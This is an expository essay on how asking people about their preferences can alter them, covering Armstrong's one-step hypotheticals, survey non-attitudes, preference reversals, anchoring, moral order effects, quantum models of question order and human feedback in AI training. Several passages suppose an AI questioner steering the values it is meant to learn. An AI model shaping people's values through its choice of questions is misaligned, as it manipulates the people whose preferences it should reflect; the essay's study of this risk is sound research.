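# When asking people about their values changes the values: eliciting human preferences for AI and other uses

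## What a question can do to the value it asks about

Preference elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state or show what they prefer or value. Pollsters, economists, doctors and AI developers all practise it, often with hypothetical questions, which ask what a person would choose or judge in an imagined case, such as "Would you accept this treatment if you fell ill?" or "How much would you pay for that painting?" These questions are easy to ask because nothing has to happen before someone can answer them. But the person often has no answer ready and works one out on the spot, which may change how they think, talk and act afterwards. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied this problem for decades, and people who want AI systems to learn human values have encountered it more recently.

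*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), by Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on what people actually value), describes a system that has to find out how much a person values a small violin. Suppose first that the system could ask unlimited hypothetical questions, at different times, in different words and about as many counterfactual situations as it needed. The person would price the violin differently in the morning, at midday and in the evening, and also when the description included the (accurate) word "handmade". The system could reconcile these prices by taking their mean, about 5.5 in Armstrong's figures. It could also give the evening prices more weight because there are fewer of them, or try to establish whether the person's liking for handmade things is strong and genuine or only fleeting. The person's meta-preferences, meaning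 their preferences about which preferences to have, would bear on each of these choices.

Nobody can question a real person in this way, because one question, or perhaps two, changes the person's attitude to the violin. Armstrong calls any further data "tainted". His remedy is to build a better model of the person instead of asking more questions about the violin. A system that had observed the person for longer might know how the prices they give vary with the time of day and with certain words. If people value different objects in much the same way, the system could use those patterns to correct a single answer.

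Years later, tailcalled, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Armstrong had it backwards and the original data were the tainted ones, since we usually expect an opinion to become more valid the longer someone thinks about it. The objection is hard to dismiss. Someone who has spent ten minutes considering who would play the violin and what else the money could buy seems better placed to name a price than someone caught off guard. Philosophers call the end point of such revision reflective equilibrium, in which a person has revised their judgments about cases and their general principles in light of each other until they fit together. But ten minutes with a good salesman will also change the price, and few people would call that an improvement. When asking has changed a person's answer, should someone who wants to learn that person's values rely on the first answer or the later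 one?

Armstrong and tailcalled disagree less about the data than about the target, the attitude that an elicitation is meant to record. "Tainted" makes sense if the target is the attitude the person held before anyone asked. If the target is the attitude the person would hold after reflection, the early answers are the poor ones. A more neutral term for what worries Armstrong is measurement effect, the part of a change in answers or attitudes that comes from having been asked. Value drift is a wider term for any change in a person's values over time, whatever its cause. If a father comes to care about violins because his daughter takes lessons, his values have drifted, but not because anyone asked him about them. A measurement effect can also occur without value drift, as when a shopper names a second price close to her first only to avoid looking foolish.

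### Armstrong's case for the first reaction

Armstrong had given his reasons in an earlier post, *One-step hypothetical preferences*. He observes that people have few of their preferences in mind at any given moment. Someone busy explaining an idea is not thinking about politics or music, but could recall their views if a friend asked. He compares this with translators, who can't reach most of their knowledge by introspection until someone gives them a sentence to translate. An account of a person's preferences therefore has to include what they would think if prompted.

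The notation is simple enough. Let M be a mental model that the person uses to think about some matter, and let S be the collection of situations that M can describe. A judgment is a function

J : S × S → ℝ

which takes two situations, a and b, and returns a number. The sign of J(a, b) gives the situation the person prefers, the size gives the strength of the preference, and swapping the two situations flips the sign, so that J(b, a) = −J(a, b). The function is partial, which means that for many pairs the person has no judgment at all. Armstrong's illustration is gossip. Compare a situation in which two people are having an affair and a friend believes a false story about it with the same situation minus the friend's false belief. A person who values honesty will judge the version with the deceived friend to be worse.

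A hypothetical, in Armstrong's sense, is any short intervention that causes the person to use some model and pass judgment within it: a question, an email, something on a television in the background. The person need not say anything; thinking is enough. Now let H be the set of short interventions that could reach the person within some period, say a week, each taken as the first in that period. The map

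f : H → {(M, J)}

assigns to every intervention the model and the judgment that it would provoke. The condition that each intervention comes first carries most of the weight here. The value f(h₁) is what the person would think if h₁ came first, f(h₂) is what the same person would think if h₂ came first, and no actual week contains both. Nobody can observe the whole map, and Armstrong accepts this. He wants an AI system to estimate f and to estimate the person's preferences from that.

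He wants an "unvarnished initial reaction", so he keeps the interventions short, and first in their period, to avoid giving the AI "too much power to change, rather than reflect, the human's values". This argument is about power more than accuracy, and tailcalled's objection does not refute it. A system allowed to count later answers could also count answers it caused by its choice of questions. Someone can believe that reflection improves opinions and still not want the questioner to steer it.

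Armstrong also proposes asking people about issues that are new to them, such as an unfamiliar philosophical thought experiment, or whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe. He calls these questions one-step hypotheticals and describes them as a first tentative step of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The person stays the same and only the problem is new. This brings Armstrong closer to tailcalled, because the Neanderthal question takes some thought to answer and most people had no answer before they heard it. Armstrong allows one step of reflection, while tailcalled would allow more. The concern about power is a reason to stop early, but it does not show that one step is the right number.

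A reader called avturchin asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force a choice that the person then sticks to for the sake of consistency. He wrote that he could give a random answer about Neanderthal rights and later rationalise why it should be true. Armstrong's reply on randomness was that both things happen. He expects answers to novel questions to contradict one another, depending on phrasing and timing, more than answers to ordinary questions do. But he does not expect them to be completely random, and he regards the pattern of contradictions as information. He thought the later rationalising was beside the point, since nobody proposes to carry out all these interventions. This is a correct defence of the definition, because f contains only first reactions, but it does not solve the problem in practice. Once a system has asked a real person about Neanderthals, that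 person may well rationalise the answer, and every later estimate would then describe someone who has done so, as in the violin example.

Another reader doubted the sign rule. If I prefer an apple today and an orange tomorrow, J(apple, orange) seems to have changed sign although the fruits are the same. Armstrong treats this as a preference that depends on circumstances. That resolves the contradiction, but it may resolve too many others. Having been asked about apples the day before is also a circumstance, and with enough such conditions no answer ever contradicts another. To get further, one has to say what kind of change took place.

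### Four readings of a changed answer

Suppose a woman says she would pay 40 for the violin and, several questions later, says 70. We can't tell from the two figures alone why her answer changed.

The difference may be noise. People can rate a film seven out of ten one evening and eight the next without changing their minds, which survey researchers call response instability. In the extreme case, the person has no view and answers only because somebody asked. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One participant rated the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. There is no point in asking which of those ratings was distorted. Averaging helps with ordinary noise, but only when the person has a view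 for the answers to scatter around.

A later answer may also differ because the person has discovered a preference she already had. For example, a child refuses a dish, tastes it at her aunt's insistence and asks for more. She had the taste all along but did not know it. The economist Charles Plott generalised this idea as the discovered preference hypothesis. As Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, the hypothesis holds that people have stable underlying preferences and discover them through experience and sufficient incentives. *Preference discovery* (2025) reports an online experiment on the limits of such learning. The experimenters assigned participants tastes for fictitious goods, and participants had to learn these tastes by trying the goods. They learned most of their tastes but not all, and reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds.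 Later choices can count as better in this experiment because the experimenters had fixed the right answers beforehand, but nobody has such a set of answers for a person's actual values.

A second question can sometimes help people discover what they prefer, as tasting something can. In emails that Sugden published, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled asking people whether they would buy another theatre ticket after losing the first, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who heard the lost-ticket question first often changed their answer from not buying to buying when they heard the lost-cash question. In the reverse order, they said they would buy both times. Kahneman inferred that people regard the answer about cash as closer to their "true self". But when he confronted people with their conflicting choices about a policy described once in lives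 saved and once in lives lost, they had no idea which choice to keep. These were informal observations, and Sugden doubts that people have a true self of the required kind. Still, people tended to settle on buying the ticket whichever question came first, which is roughly what one would expect if they were discovering a preference.

Sometimes a question leads a person to construct a preference on the spot. Suppose someone stops a man in the street and asks whether the town should build a tram line. He has never thought about it, but he sat in traffic that morning, and he says yes. A week later, after a tax bill arrives, he says no. Neither answer reports a view he held beforehand. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed research in which formally equivalent ways of asking produced systematically different answers. He opens with a passage by Amos Tversky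 and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last insists that they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence on preferences favours the last umpire. If he is right about a given matter, both sides of the dispute over the violin have a problem, because there was no earlier attitude for later questions to taint, and longer thought may only mean constructing an answer from more considerations. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a constructed answer still carries some information about which considerations a person gives weight to, though it may not hold in another context.

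Finally, asking may change a person's values for good. Suppose a woman fills in a survey about animal farming, keeps thinking about the questions, and by spring has stopped eating meat. Her new attitude is as real as the old one and predicts what she will buy. But measuring a shift straight after the questions can't show whether it will last. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on a series of other people's dilemmas and fill in a questionnaire about their own values each time. For the second dilemma, some discussed it with a chatbot that was instructed not to recommend anything, while the rest read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Straight afterwards, the chatbot group gave personal values more priority relative to social values than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. By the next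 dilemma the difference had shrunk to near zero, which the researchers would have missed if they had stopped after the second. Because a conversation involves much more than a question, the study provides little evidence about how strongly questions alone affect values.

Unlike noise, a lasting change in someone's values raises the question of whether the questioner was entitled to cause it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. The survey on animal farming could be permissible or manipulative, depending on who wrote it and why. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which calls elicitation "itself an intervention in preference formation", reviews research in which making a choice altered people's preferences most often when those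 preferences were already weak or uncertain. One-step hypotheticals may be especially prone to this effect because they are deliberately about issues that people have not yet considered.

### Human feedback in the training of AI

AI developers ask people questions of this sort on a large scale, chiefly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues describe three stages. First, annotators, the people recruited to give feedback, read two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer, or rate a single response. Second, a separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict these judgments, often using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a person picks one over the other. Third, the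 developers adjust the language model so that its responses earn high predicted scores. The procedure rests on the assumptions that each annotator has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of annotators who disagree recovers a true signal. Annotators judge only a small share of the model's responses and the reward model is used to score the rest, so a quirk in how annotators reached their answers can spread through the finished system. Developers now also train models on tasks with answers that a computer can check, but human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

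RLHF researchers differ on how to treat answers that change. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* argues, much as tailcalled does, that people form preferences in new contexts through reflection, and it uses a language model to help them reflect and put their values into words for the AI system. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) goes further and uses the measurement effect deliberately. The experimenters changed only the wording of the question, asking one group which of two paths "reflects better decision-making", so that people's answers would fit the mathematical model of preference that the learning algorithm assumed. Data collected with this kind of wording led to near-optimal behaviour more often than data from a neutral question. By contrast, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", a change in labels over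 time, among the common sources of error in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter it. But an annotator who has grown stricter about harmful replies after a thousand comparisons may be tired, or she may have learned to recognise harm that she missed on her first day, in which case a calibration task that returned her to her original standard would undo that learning.

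## Answers made up when the question is asked

People who audit annotators for drift assume that the annotators had a standard to begin with. Survey researchers similarly assumed that voters held opinions before being asked about them. They began to doubt this in the 1960s, after asking the same people the same questions more than once.

### Non-attitudes and mixed feelings

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) analyzed interviews with the same American voters, repeated several times over four years. On a typical policy question, about 65% of people took the same side in interviews two years apart, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Party loyalty was far more stable. Surprisingly, people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as accurately as their answers in the second did. If people had been changing their minds gradually,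 the second interview should have been the better predictor.

Converse could think of only one plausible population that would behave like this, in which some people hold a firm view that never changes and everyone else answers at random. If 30 people in 100 have firm views and 70 toss a coin, then 30 + 35 = 65 take the same side twice, which matches Converse's thirteen in twenty. About 17 of the coin-tossers take the same side three times running, and nobody could tell them apart from the people with firm views.

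Converse tested this model on the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, an abstract matter on which little had happened to change anyone's mind. The model fitted the answers almost perfectly, and he estimated that less than a fifth of the electorate had real opinions on the question. It fitted other issues somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds. People who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers about it, so the questions worked well enough for people who had thought about the matter.

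Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, accepted that people's answers are unstable but not that people choose them at random. They describe a teacher who in May wanted the government to spend more because the schools were in crisis. A month later the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher seems to have had at least two attitudes, rather than none, and to have used one at a time.

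On their account, a consideration is any reason to favour one side of an issue, and most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. People answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind. Which ones come to mind is largely a matter of chance, though recent thoughts have an advantage. If 80 per cent of a woman's considerations on an issue are liberal and she answers from a single one each time, she will give liberal answers 80 per cent of the time in the long run, but her answers on any two occasions will match only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A population of such people, some leaning each way, would look much like Converse's, even though everyone in it had a view. A third interview barely helps to tell the two populations apart. If everyone leaned 77 to 23, about 65 in 100 would take the same side twice and about 47 would take the same side three times. Converse's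 mixture of 30 and 70 gives almost the same figures.

Zaller and Feldman therefore asked people what they were thinking. In 1987 interviewers questioned 457 Americans about jobs, government services and aid to black Americans, and questioned 360 of them again a month later. Some people described their thoughts just after answering, while others had to say what the question brought to mind before they answered. About three quarters of those who described their thoughts first showed some sign of conflict. Among those who described them afterwards, people whose remarks all pointed the same way in both interviews repeated their answer 87 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the issue. People whose remarks were evenly balanced did so 50 to 59 per cent of the time, although there were only seven to eleven of them per issue. Conflict within a single interview barely predicted whether people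 would change their answers. Like the teacher, they could sound quite certain each time and not notice that they had changed sides.

The sampling account also explains why earlier questions affect answers to later ones. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37 per cent of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, 73 per cent said they would, presumably because the earlier question had brought fairness to mind. Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, whom Zaller and Feldman also cite, found such effects even among people who considered an issue very important but had mixed feelings about it. These people's answers shifted by 19 percentage points on average, and by 36 on defence spending. Other people's answers hardly changed.

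The theory has limits. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) varied how questions framed four issues, and support changed on two of them. Much later, he acknowledged that his model of opinion had overlooked attitudes that are harder to shape, including those of people who follow one issue closely because it matters to them. Converse had also found such people.

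Anyone trying to learn people's values needs to know whether an unstable answer comes from mixed feelings or from answering at random. Repeated questions will eventually show that a person with mixed feelings leans one way 80 per cent of the time, but someone who answers at random has no leaning to find. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an AI annotator that picks one reply over another in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference worth using. Repeating the same questionnaire can mislead even about people with mixed feelings, because it brings the same considerations to mind each time.

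### Choices and prices that disagree

Having considerations is not yet having a preference, because someone still has to weigh them, and the weights may depend on the kind of answer the questioner wants. The standard demonstration comes from Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). One of their bets offers a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. Another offers a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The average winnings are nearly identical:

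0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95
0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94

Suppose a man chooses the safe bet over the long shot. He then has to name the lowest price at which he would sell each bet if he owned it, and he says $3.80 for the safe bet and $5 for the long shot. By these prices, he values the long shot more, so he should have chosen it. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot whenever they had chosen the safe bet of a pair.

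The usual explanation is that people asked to price a bet start from the amount they could win, here $16, and don't adjust downwards far enough. When they choose between bets, they give more weight to the chance of winning. Plott and his fellow economist David Grether suspected that weak incentives or some other flaw in the experiments caused the reversals. In 1979 they repeated the work with controls for these explanations, and the reversals still occurred. In a later review, Slovic therefore treats reversals as evidence that people have no single ranking of bets that both methods could measure. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether the choice or the price was the mistake.

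In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described two extreme views of what people have in mind before they are asked about their values. In one, they have articulated values, a ready answer to almost anything, and the questioner need only ask clearly. In the other, they have a few basic values and must work out everything else when someone asks. Fischhoff thought the truth depends on the topic. People are more likely to have an answer ready if the matter is familiar and they have lived with its consequences, and less likely if it sets their roles against each other, such as parent and taxpayer. A questioner who mistakes improvised answers for settled ones will report them with false precision. There is also a risk in wrongly assuming that people are improvising, because a questioner who then offers help in thinking may talk them out of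 what they believed.

### Coherent arbitrariness

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested how much an irrelevant number could change what people would pay for a product. The study showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers above the median named prices 57 to 107 per cent higher than the other students did. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they knew which of the two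 they preferred even though they did not know how much either was worth to them.

A student who has never used a cordless keyboard might reasonably take a hint about its value from any source, so the later experiments used something people could sample in full beforehand, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. In one experiment, 132 people heard it for 30 seconds. Some then answered a hypothetical question about whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others answered the same question for 50 cents, and the rest answered neither. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, with real money at stake. The average was 60 cents after the 50-cent question, 40 cents after the 10-cent question and 44 cents with no earlier question. All three groups wanted more for longer noises, in much the same proportions. The differences between the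 groups persisted through nine rounds of pricing.

Ariely and his co-authors call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that a person starts with a wide range of acceptable prices and that almost anything can settle where in the range the first answer falls. Later answers then have to fit the first. Somebody who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary bottle of wine can hardly offer less for a rare one. People who made up their first price and remembered it would still pay more for better things and ask for more money to put up with worse ones, so an economist who saw only the later answers might mistakenly conclude that stable preferences lay behind the prices.

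In another experiment, 44 people priced three different noises, with a hypothetical question before each. The questions mentioned 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order for half the people and in reverse for the rest. For the third noise, people who had started at 10 cents and just seen 90 asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started at 90 and just seen 10 asked for 63. The first amount still had more influence than the latest, although it had concerned a different noise. Everyone had seen all three amounts by then, so the order should not have mattered if people had treated the amounts as information.

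Armstrong would keep the first price, but that price is the most exposed to arbitrary details of the question, so there is little reason to prefer it as the unaltered one. The same details influence the later prices, which makes their effect look like a settled value. Even the 44 cents that people asked for without a hypothetical question need not be the true price, because those people also needed a starting point.

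In an experiment with longer noises, 90 students converted the first three digits of their social security number into dollars and cents. Those with higher numbers again wanted more money, $5.76 on average against $3.55. The students then ranked five minutes of the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or discovering that the milk had gone off, and this ranking did not depend on the number. They apparently already had a fairly steady idea of how bad the noise was compared with other nuisances, but lacked a way to convert it into money.

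Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec went further in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, reporting cases in which people could not tell whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it. Students who were first asked whether they would pay to hear their professor read poetry then treated the reading as worth paying for, while those first asked whether they would attend if they were paid treated it as a chore. Apparently, a question that assumes an experience is good or bad can lead people to see it that way.

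Later research supports anchoring, this pull of an earlier number, but gives less support to the most striking demonstrations. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after a correction for unpublished null results. Most of those studies did not ask about prices, though. The effect was smaller or absent when the number was random or when people had money at stake, and both were true of the experiment with social security numbers. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) pooled earlier studies with new replications and found the effect on willingness to pay generally robust. *The Robustness of the Anchoring Effect in Valuation Tasks* (Brzozowicz, 2020) reported four laboratory experiments with a cosmetic product. Only the real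 price of a similar product, which is sensible to take into account, changed what people would pay. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect that they could not distinguish from chance. It seems safe to conclude that an earlier number often shifts a stated price, but the evidence does not show that any number will triple it.

### Moral judgments in a different order

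Few people have had reason to work out what a noise is worth to them. Moral judgments might be more stable, especially among people who think about them for a living. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) by comparing several hundred professional philosophers with academics from other fields and people outside universities. Some of the cases came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. Many people approve of diverting the trolley but condemn the push.

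People who considered the push first were more inclined to judge the two acts alike, because after condemning one way of sacrificing a person to save five, they were harder on the other. Considering the switch first did not have the same effect, presumably because the push still looks bad to someone who has just approved of the switch. The order effects among philosophers were about as large as those in the comparison groups. Order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed at the end, including the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm that someone intends as a means from harm that they merely foresee. Reflective equilibrium relies on using judgments about cases to revise principles, and principles to revise judgments about cases. If the order of the cases can decide which principle a person adopts, two people with the same starting intuitions might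 reach different equilibria because they considered the cases in different orders.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers show order effects because they answer too fast. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. The order effects did not shrink. They were also no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the issue or said they had held a stable opinion before the study. This is a problem for tailcalled's view that opinions improve with thought, although a brief pause in an online questionnaire is much less reflection than tailcalled had in mind.

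Joanna Demaree-Cotton, in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016), reanalysed studies of this kind and argued that wording and order leave most people's moral judgments unchanged. Two groups' averages can differ because a minority would change their answers, even if everyone else would answer the same either way. So these effects don't show that people mostly improvise their moral judgments. But an experimenter who has asked each person in only one order can't tell who belongs to the minority, and the philosophers' own reports of stability did not identify them.

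### A formal account of question order

In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (2014), Zheng Wang, Tyler Solloway, Richard Shiffrin and Jerome Busemeyer expressed mathematically the idea that answering a question changes the person who answers it. They borrowed the mathematics that physicists use for measurements that disturb what they measure, but did not claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

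The model represents a person's state of mind as an arrow ψ of length 1. A yes-or-no question A has a set of directions that stand for "yes", and the probability of a yes is the squared length of the arrow's shadow, or projection, on those directions. When the person answers yes, the arrow moves to where its shadow lay, and the next answer comes from there. Before the question, the person was not secretly a yes or a no. Let A and B also stand for the operations of projecting onto the "yes" directions of two questions. Projecting onto "no" is then I − A or I − B, where I leaves the arrow as it is. The probabilities of two matching answers, with A first, are

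p(yes to A, then yes to B) = ⟨ψ, ABA ψ⟩
p(no to A, then no to B) = ⟨ψ, (I − A)(I − B)(I − A) ψ⟩

The order matters whenever AB and BA are different operations. But multiplying out the second expression gives I − A − B + AB + BA − ABA. Adding ABA from the first leaves

I − A − B + AB + BA

which stays the same when A and B change places. So even if asking in a different order changes how many people say yes to each question, it must not change the total share of people who give matching answers. Wang and colleagues call this the QQ equality, for "quantum question".

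They illustrated it with a 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the sample got the Clinton question first. The figures leave out people who gave no opinion.

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Clinton yes, Gore no | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Clinton no, Gore yes | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |

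Clinton rose from 53 to 59 per cent when he came second, while Gore fell from 76 to 67. The two middle rows add up to about 22 per cent in both orders, so about 78 per cent of respondents gave matching answers in each order, as the equality requires. Wang and colleagues found strong support for the equality in 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 respondents, and two laboratory experiments. One known exception is a pair of questions about disgraced baseball players, where the interviewer supplied background facts with each question. The derivation assumes that only the questions change the person's state, so this exception counts little against the equality.

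It is less clear that the equality shows anything about states of mind, because ordinary probability can produce it too. Suppose that everyone has a settled opinion of both men, but some people who trust only one of them dislike seeming inconsistent and repeat their first answer. A woman who trusts Gore but not Clinton will then say no twice if Clinton comes first and yes twice if Gore does, so her answers match in either order. As long as the same people repeat themselves in both orders, the total share of matching answers stays the same, and the QQ equality follows. This model also predicts that each of the middle rows stays the same. In the Gallup poll they differ by about two points, which could easily be chance in a sample of about a thousand. David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder (2018), in *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human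 Judgments*, developed models based on ordinary probability that can account for the equality.

Defenders of the quantum model can answer that it predicted the equality in advance, with no numbers to adjust, whereas the rival has to assume that people repeat themselves equally in both orders and needs a further assumption for pairs of questions that push answers apart. But in its simplest form, where each answer has a single direction, the quantum model requires the chance of a yes to B after a yes to A to equal the chance of a yes to A after a yes to B. Among people who called Clinton honest when asked about him first, 92 per cent then said the same of Gore, while among those who called Gore honest when asked about him first, only 74 per cent then said the same of Clinton. Thomas Boyer-Kassem, Sébastien Duchêne and Eric Guerci (2016) tested this requirement in *Testing Quantum-Like Models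 of Judgment for Question Order Effect* and found that it failed across many data sets. Allowing an answer to have several directions removes the requirement but makes the model more flexible.

Both models fit the same table, but in the quantum model nobody had a definite answer before the interviewer spoke, while in the copying model everybody did. Asking one question at a time, or asking different people, would have revealed those answers. An order effect is therefore good evidence that asking changed what people said, but weak evidence that they had no definite answer beforehand.

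### The case for discovery

Plott's discovered preference hypothesis is a more hopeful explanation of all these findings. In *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he described three stages. At first, people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, and their choices look inconsistent. With practice and real incentives, their choices come to reflect what they want. Eventually they also take into account that other people are doing the same. On this view, the experiments that found reversals and arbitrary prices tested people in the first stage.

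Some evidence supports him. James Cox and David Grether (1996) put the two kinds of bet into repeated auctions with real money, and after several rounds the usual pattern of reversals largely disappeared. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, found that an arbitrary number influenced the wage people demanded for a task more if they had less education and less experience of the labour market. People who have often sold their labour may have learned what an hour of it is worth to them, though people with more education and experience also differ in many other ways. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, say most researchers take a middle position, that people construct preferences when they are new to something. This position does not require that people had a hidden preference all along.

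The noise experiments are harder for Plott to explain. People heard the noise before they priced it, and those who won a round heard it again. High prices also cost them money. People who had started from 50 cents earned $1.53 on average, compared with $2.16 for those who had started from 10 cents. The 50-cent group had an incentive to correct themselves, but after nine rounds they had not. Plott could reply that nine rounds in 25 minutes is not much practice.

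Ariely and colleagues also ran the experiment as an auction, with 53 people in groups of six to eight. In each round, the three lowest bidders heard the noise and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. For a 60-second noise, people who had first considered a payment of 10 cents asked for 67 cents on average, and those who had first considered $1 asked for $2.11. Bids within each group tended to draw closer together over the rounds, but the groups that had started high did not approach those that had started low. Someone who watched only one group might have concluded that its members were discovering what the noise was worth to them. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden similarly reported in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003) that people's bids moved towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. This effect may also explain some of what Cox and Grether found, since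 people in their auctions adjusted their bids to the market price.

Whether answers settle down is therefore a poor test of whether people are discovering values they already had. A better test is to give people with different starting points the same experience and see whether their answers converge. The money prices people put on the noise did not converge, at least over nine rounds. Rankings of the noise among other annoyances came closer to passing, since students ranked it much the same whatever number they had started from.

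## Changes that outlast the question

The experiment in which people priced the noise lasted 25 minutes, and nobody checked a week later what they thought of it. To learn whether a question has changed someone's values, and not just their next answer, researchers have to follow up after the interview and preferably observe what the person does. Psychologists use the term "question-behaviour effect" for cases where answering questions about a behaviour changes how people later act.

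### Predictions that come true

In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980), Steven Sherman had an interviewer telephone residents of Bloomington, Indiana, and ask what they would do if someone invited them to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Nearly half predicted that they would agree. When a caller made the actual request a few days later, 31 per cent of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with only 4 per cent of people who had not made one. Predicting had made people more likely to agree, which made their predictions much more accurate. A researcher who compared only these people's predictions with their later behaviour would have thought that they knew themselves fairly well.

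Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein found a similar effect on shopping in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (1993), which drew on surveys of more than 40,000 American households. Households that were asked whether they intended to buy a car in the next six months bought cars at a rate about a third higher than households that were not asked. Because few households buy a car in any half-year, the increase was roughly one extra car per hundred households. Repeated questions made households with little intention of buying less likely to buy. The questions seem to have strengthened the inclinations people already had.

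In the best-known experiment, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues telephoned students at Ohio State University before the American presidential election of 1984 and asked some of them whether they expected to vote. About 87 per cent of these students voted, compared with 62 per cent of those who had not been asked. But the experiment had only a few dozen participants, so any effect it detected, including one due to chance, would have to look very large. Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich tried again with 1,160 voters in 2000 and found no increase in turnout. In 2008, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers tested telephone scripts on a list of more than 280,000 people in Pennsylvania. Asking people whether they intended to vote made no clear difference. When callers also got people to make a plan, by asking what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing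 beforehand, turnout rose by about four percentage points among those who took the call.

Several teams have pooled the experiments on voting, health, shopping and other behaviour. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) covered all these fields, as did a 2016 review by Sarah Wilding and her co-authors. An earlier review by Angela Rodrigues and her co-authors included only randomised trials on health, and *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) updated it. The averages below are in standard deviations.

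| Review | Experiments pooled | Average effect | Signs of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and co-authors, 2015 | 33 health trials | 0.09 | Too few small studies with null results |
| Wood and colleagues | 116 tests in many fields | 0.24 | 0.15 after a correction for missing studies |
| Wilding and co-authors, 2016 | 94 tests in many fields | 0.14 | Smaller in better-controlled studies |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 health trials | 0.06 | −0.02 in six preregistered trials |

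A 2016 meta-analysis by Eric Spangenberg and colleagues, which included unpublished experiments, also found a somewhat larger effect than Miles and colleagues did. If 50 in 100 people would do something without being asked about it, an effect of 0.24 would raise that number to about 61, and an effect of 0.06 would raise it to about 53.

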